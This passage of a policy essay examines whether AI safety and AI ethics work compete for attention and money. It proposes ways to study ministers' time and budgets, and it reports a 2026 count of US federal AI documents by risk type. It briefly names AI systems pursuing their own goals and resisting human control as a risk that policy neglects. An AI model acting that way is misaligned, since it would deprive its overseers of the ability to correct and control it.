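The separation between the two fields isn't evidence that one is displacing the other either. The sample contains 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so neither field greatly outnumbered the other at these conferences. If few people move between the fields, growth in one need not take researchers from the other, although both may compete for the same new students. The divide could still harm policy, because an official who consults only one group will hear about only some of the risks. Roytburg and Miller criticize major international reports on AI safety for largely neglecting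 bias. This criticism is unfair to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which covered bias, but it fits the 2026 edition better.

### A minister's diary

A survey experiment can't establish what happens inside a government, because participants can rate both risks highly without giving anything up, whereas a minister who spends an hour on bioweapons can't spend that hour on biased benefit systems. Ministers also rarely choose subjects from headlines alone. Their officials decide which papers reach them, and lobbyists, summits and scandals take up much of their remaining time.

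Better evidence would come from records of how governments actually used their time and money:

- Researchers could classify a minister's meetings by subject and compare the months before and after a sudden rise in concern about catastrophe. They would need a similar minister elsewhere for comparison, since an election or a scandal could change both diaries.
- Budget records could show what a department cut when it gave more to frontier risks. It might have taken the money from broadband or space research, in which case no AI programme would have lost anything.
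- Internal papers could show which proposals officials rejected and why. A note that turned down an audit of hiring tools because its staff were needed for a frontier summit would be unusually direct evidence.

Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind. Britain is a suggestive case because the same department funded the AI Security Institute and the much smaller Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended in March 2025. But the department's budget rose and fell for many reasons, and the public record doesn't show that the institute's money would otherwise have gone to work on fairness.

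### Does security crowd out both?

Some people who worry about loss of control have a similar complaint. They fear that governments that see AI as a national security issue will focus on hackers, terrorists and China, and neglect both biased systems and systems that escape control.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They used a language model to classify 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026.

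| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyber-attacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |

Almost half of the documents mention security weaknesses, about four times as many as mention discrimination and nearly nine times as many as mention AI pursuing its own goals. For detailed measures, the ratio of security to discrimination is smaller, about two to one.

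Hung and colleagues give only totals for the whole period. These are consistent with security having displaced the other two risks, but they can't show that discrimination or loss of control lost attention as security gained it. The collection also mostly leaves out general laws. Existing civil rights law covers much discrimination by AI, so Congress has less need for an AI-specific bill on it. No comparable body of older law deals with models that resist control, so the low figure for that risk is more worrying.

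Judging by the two national testing institutes, a focus on security is more likely to displace work on bias than work on loss of control. After they dropped "safety" from their names, both institutes did some work on loss of control, but neither took up discrimination. Methods for containing an intruder can be adapted to an AI agent, but they are little use against a hiring tool that works as its owner intended and still marks down applicants with foreign names.
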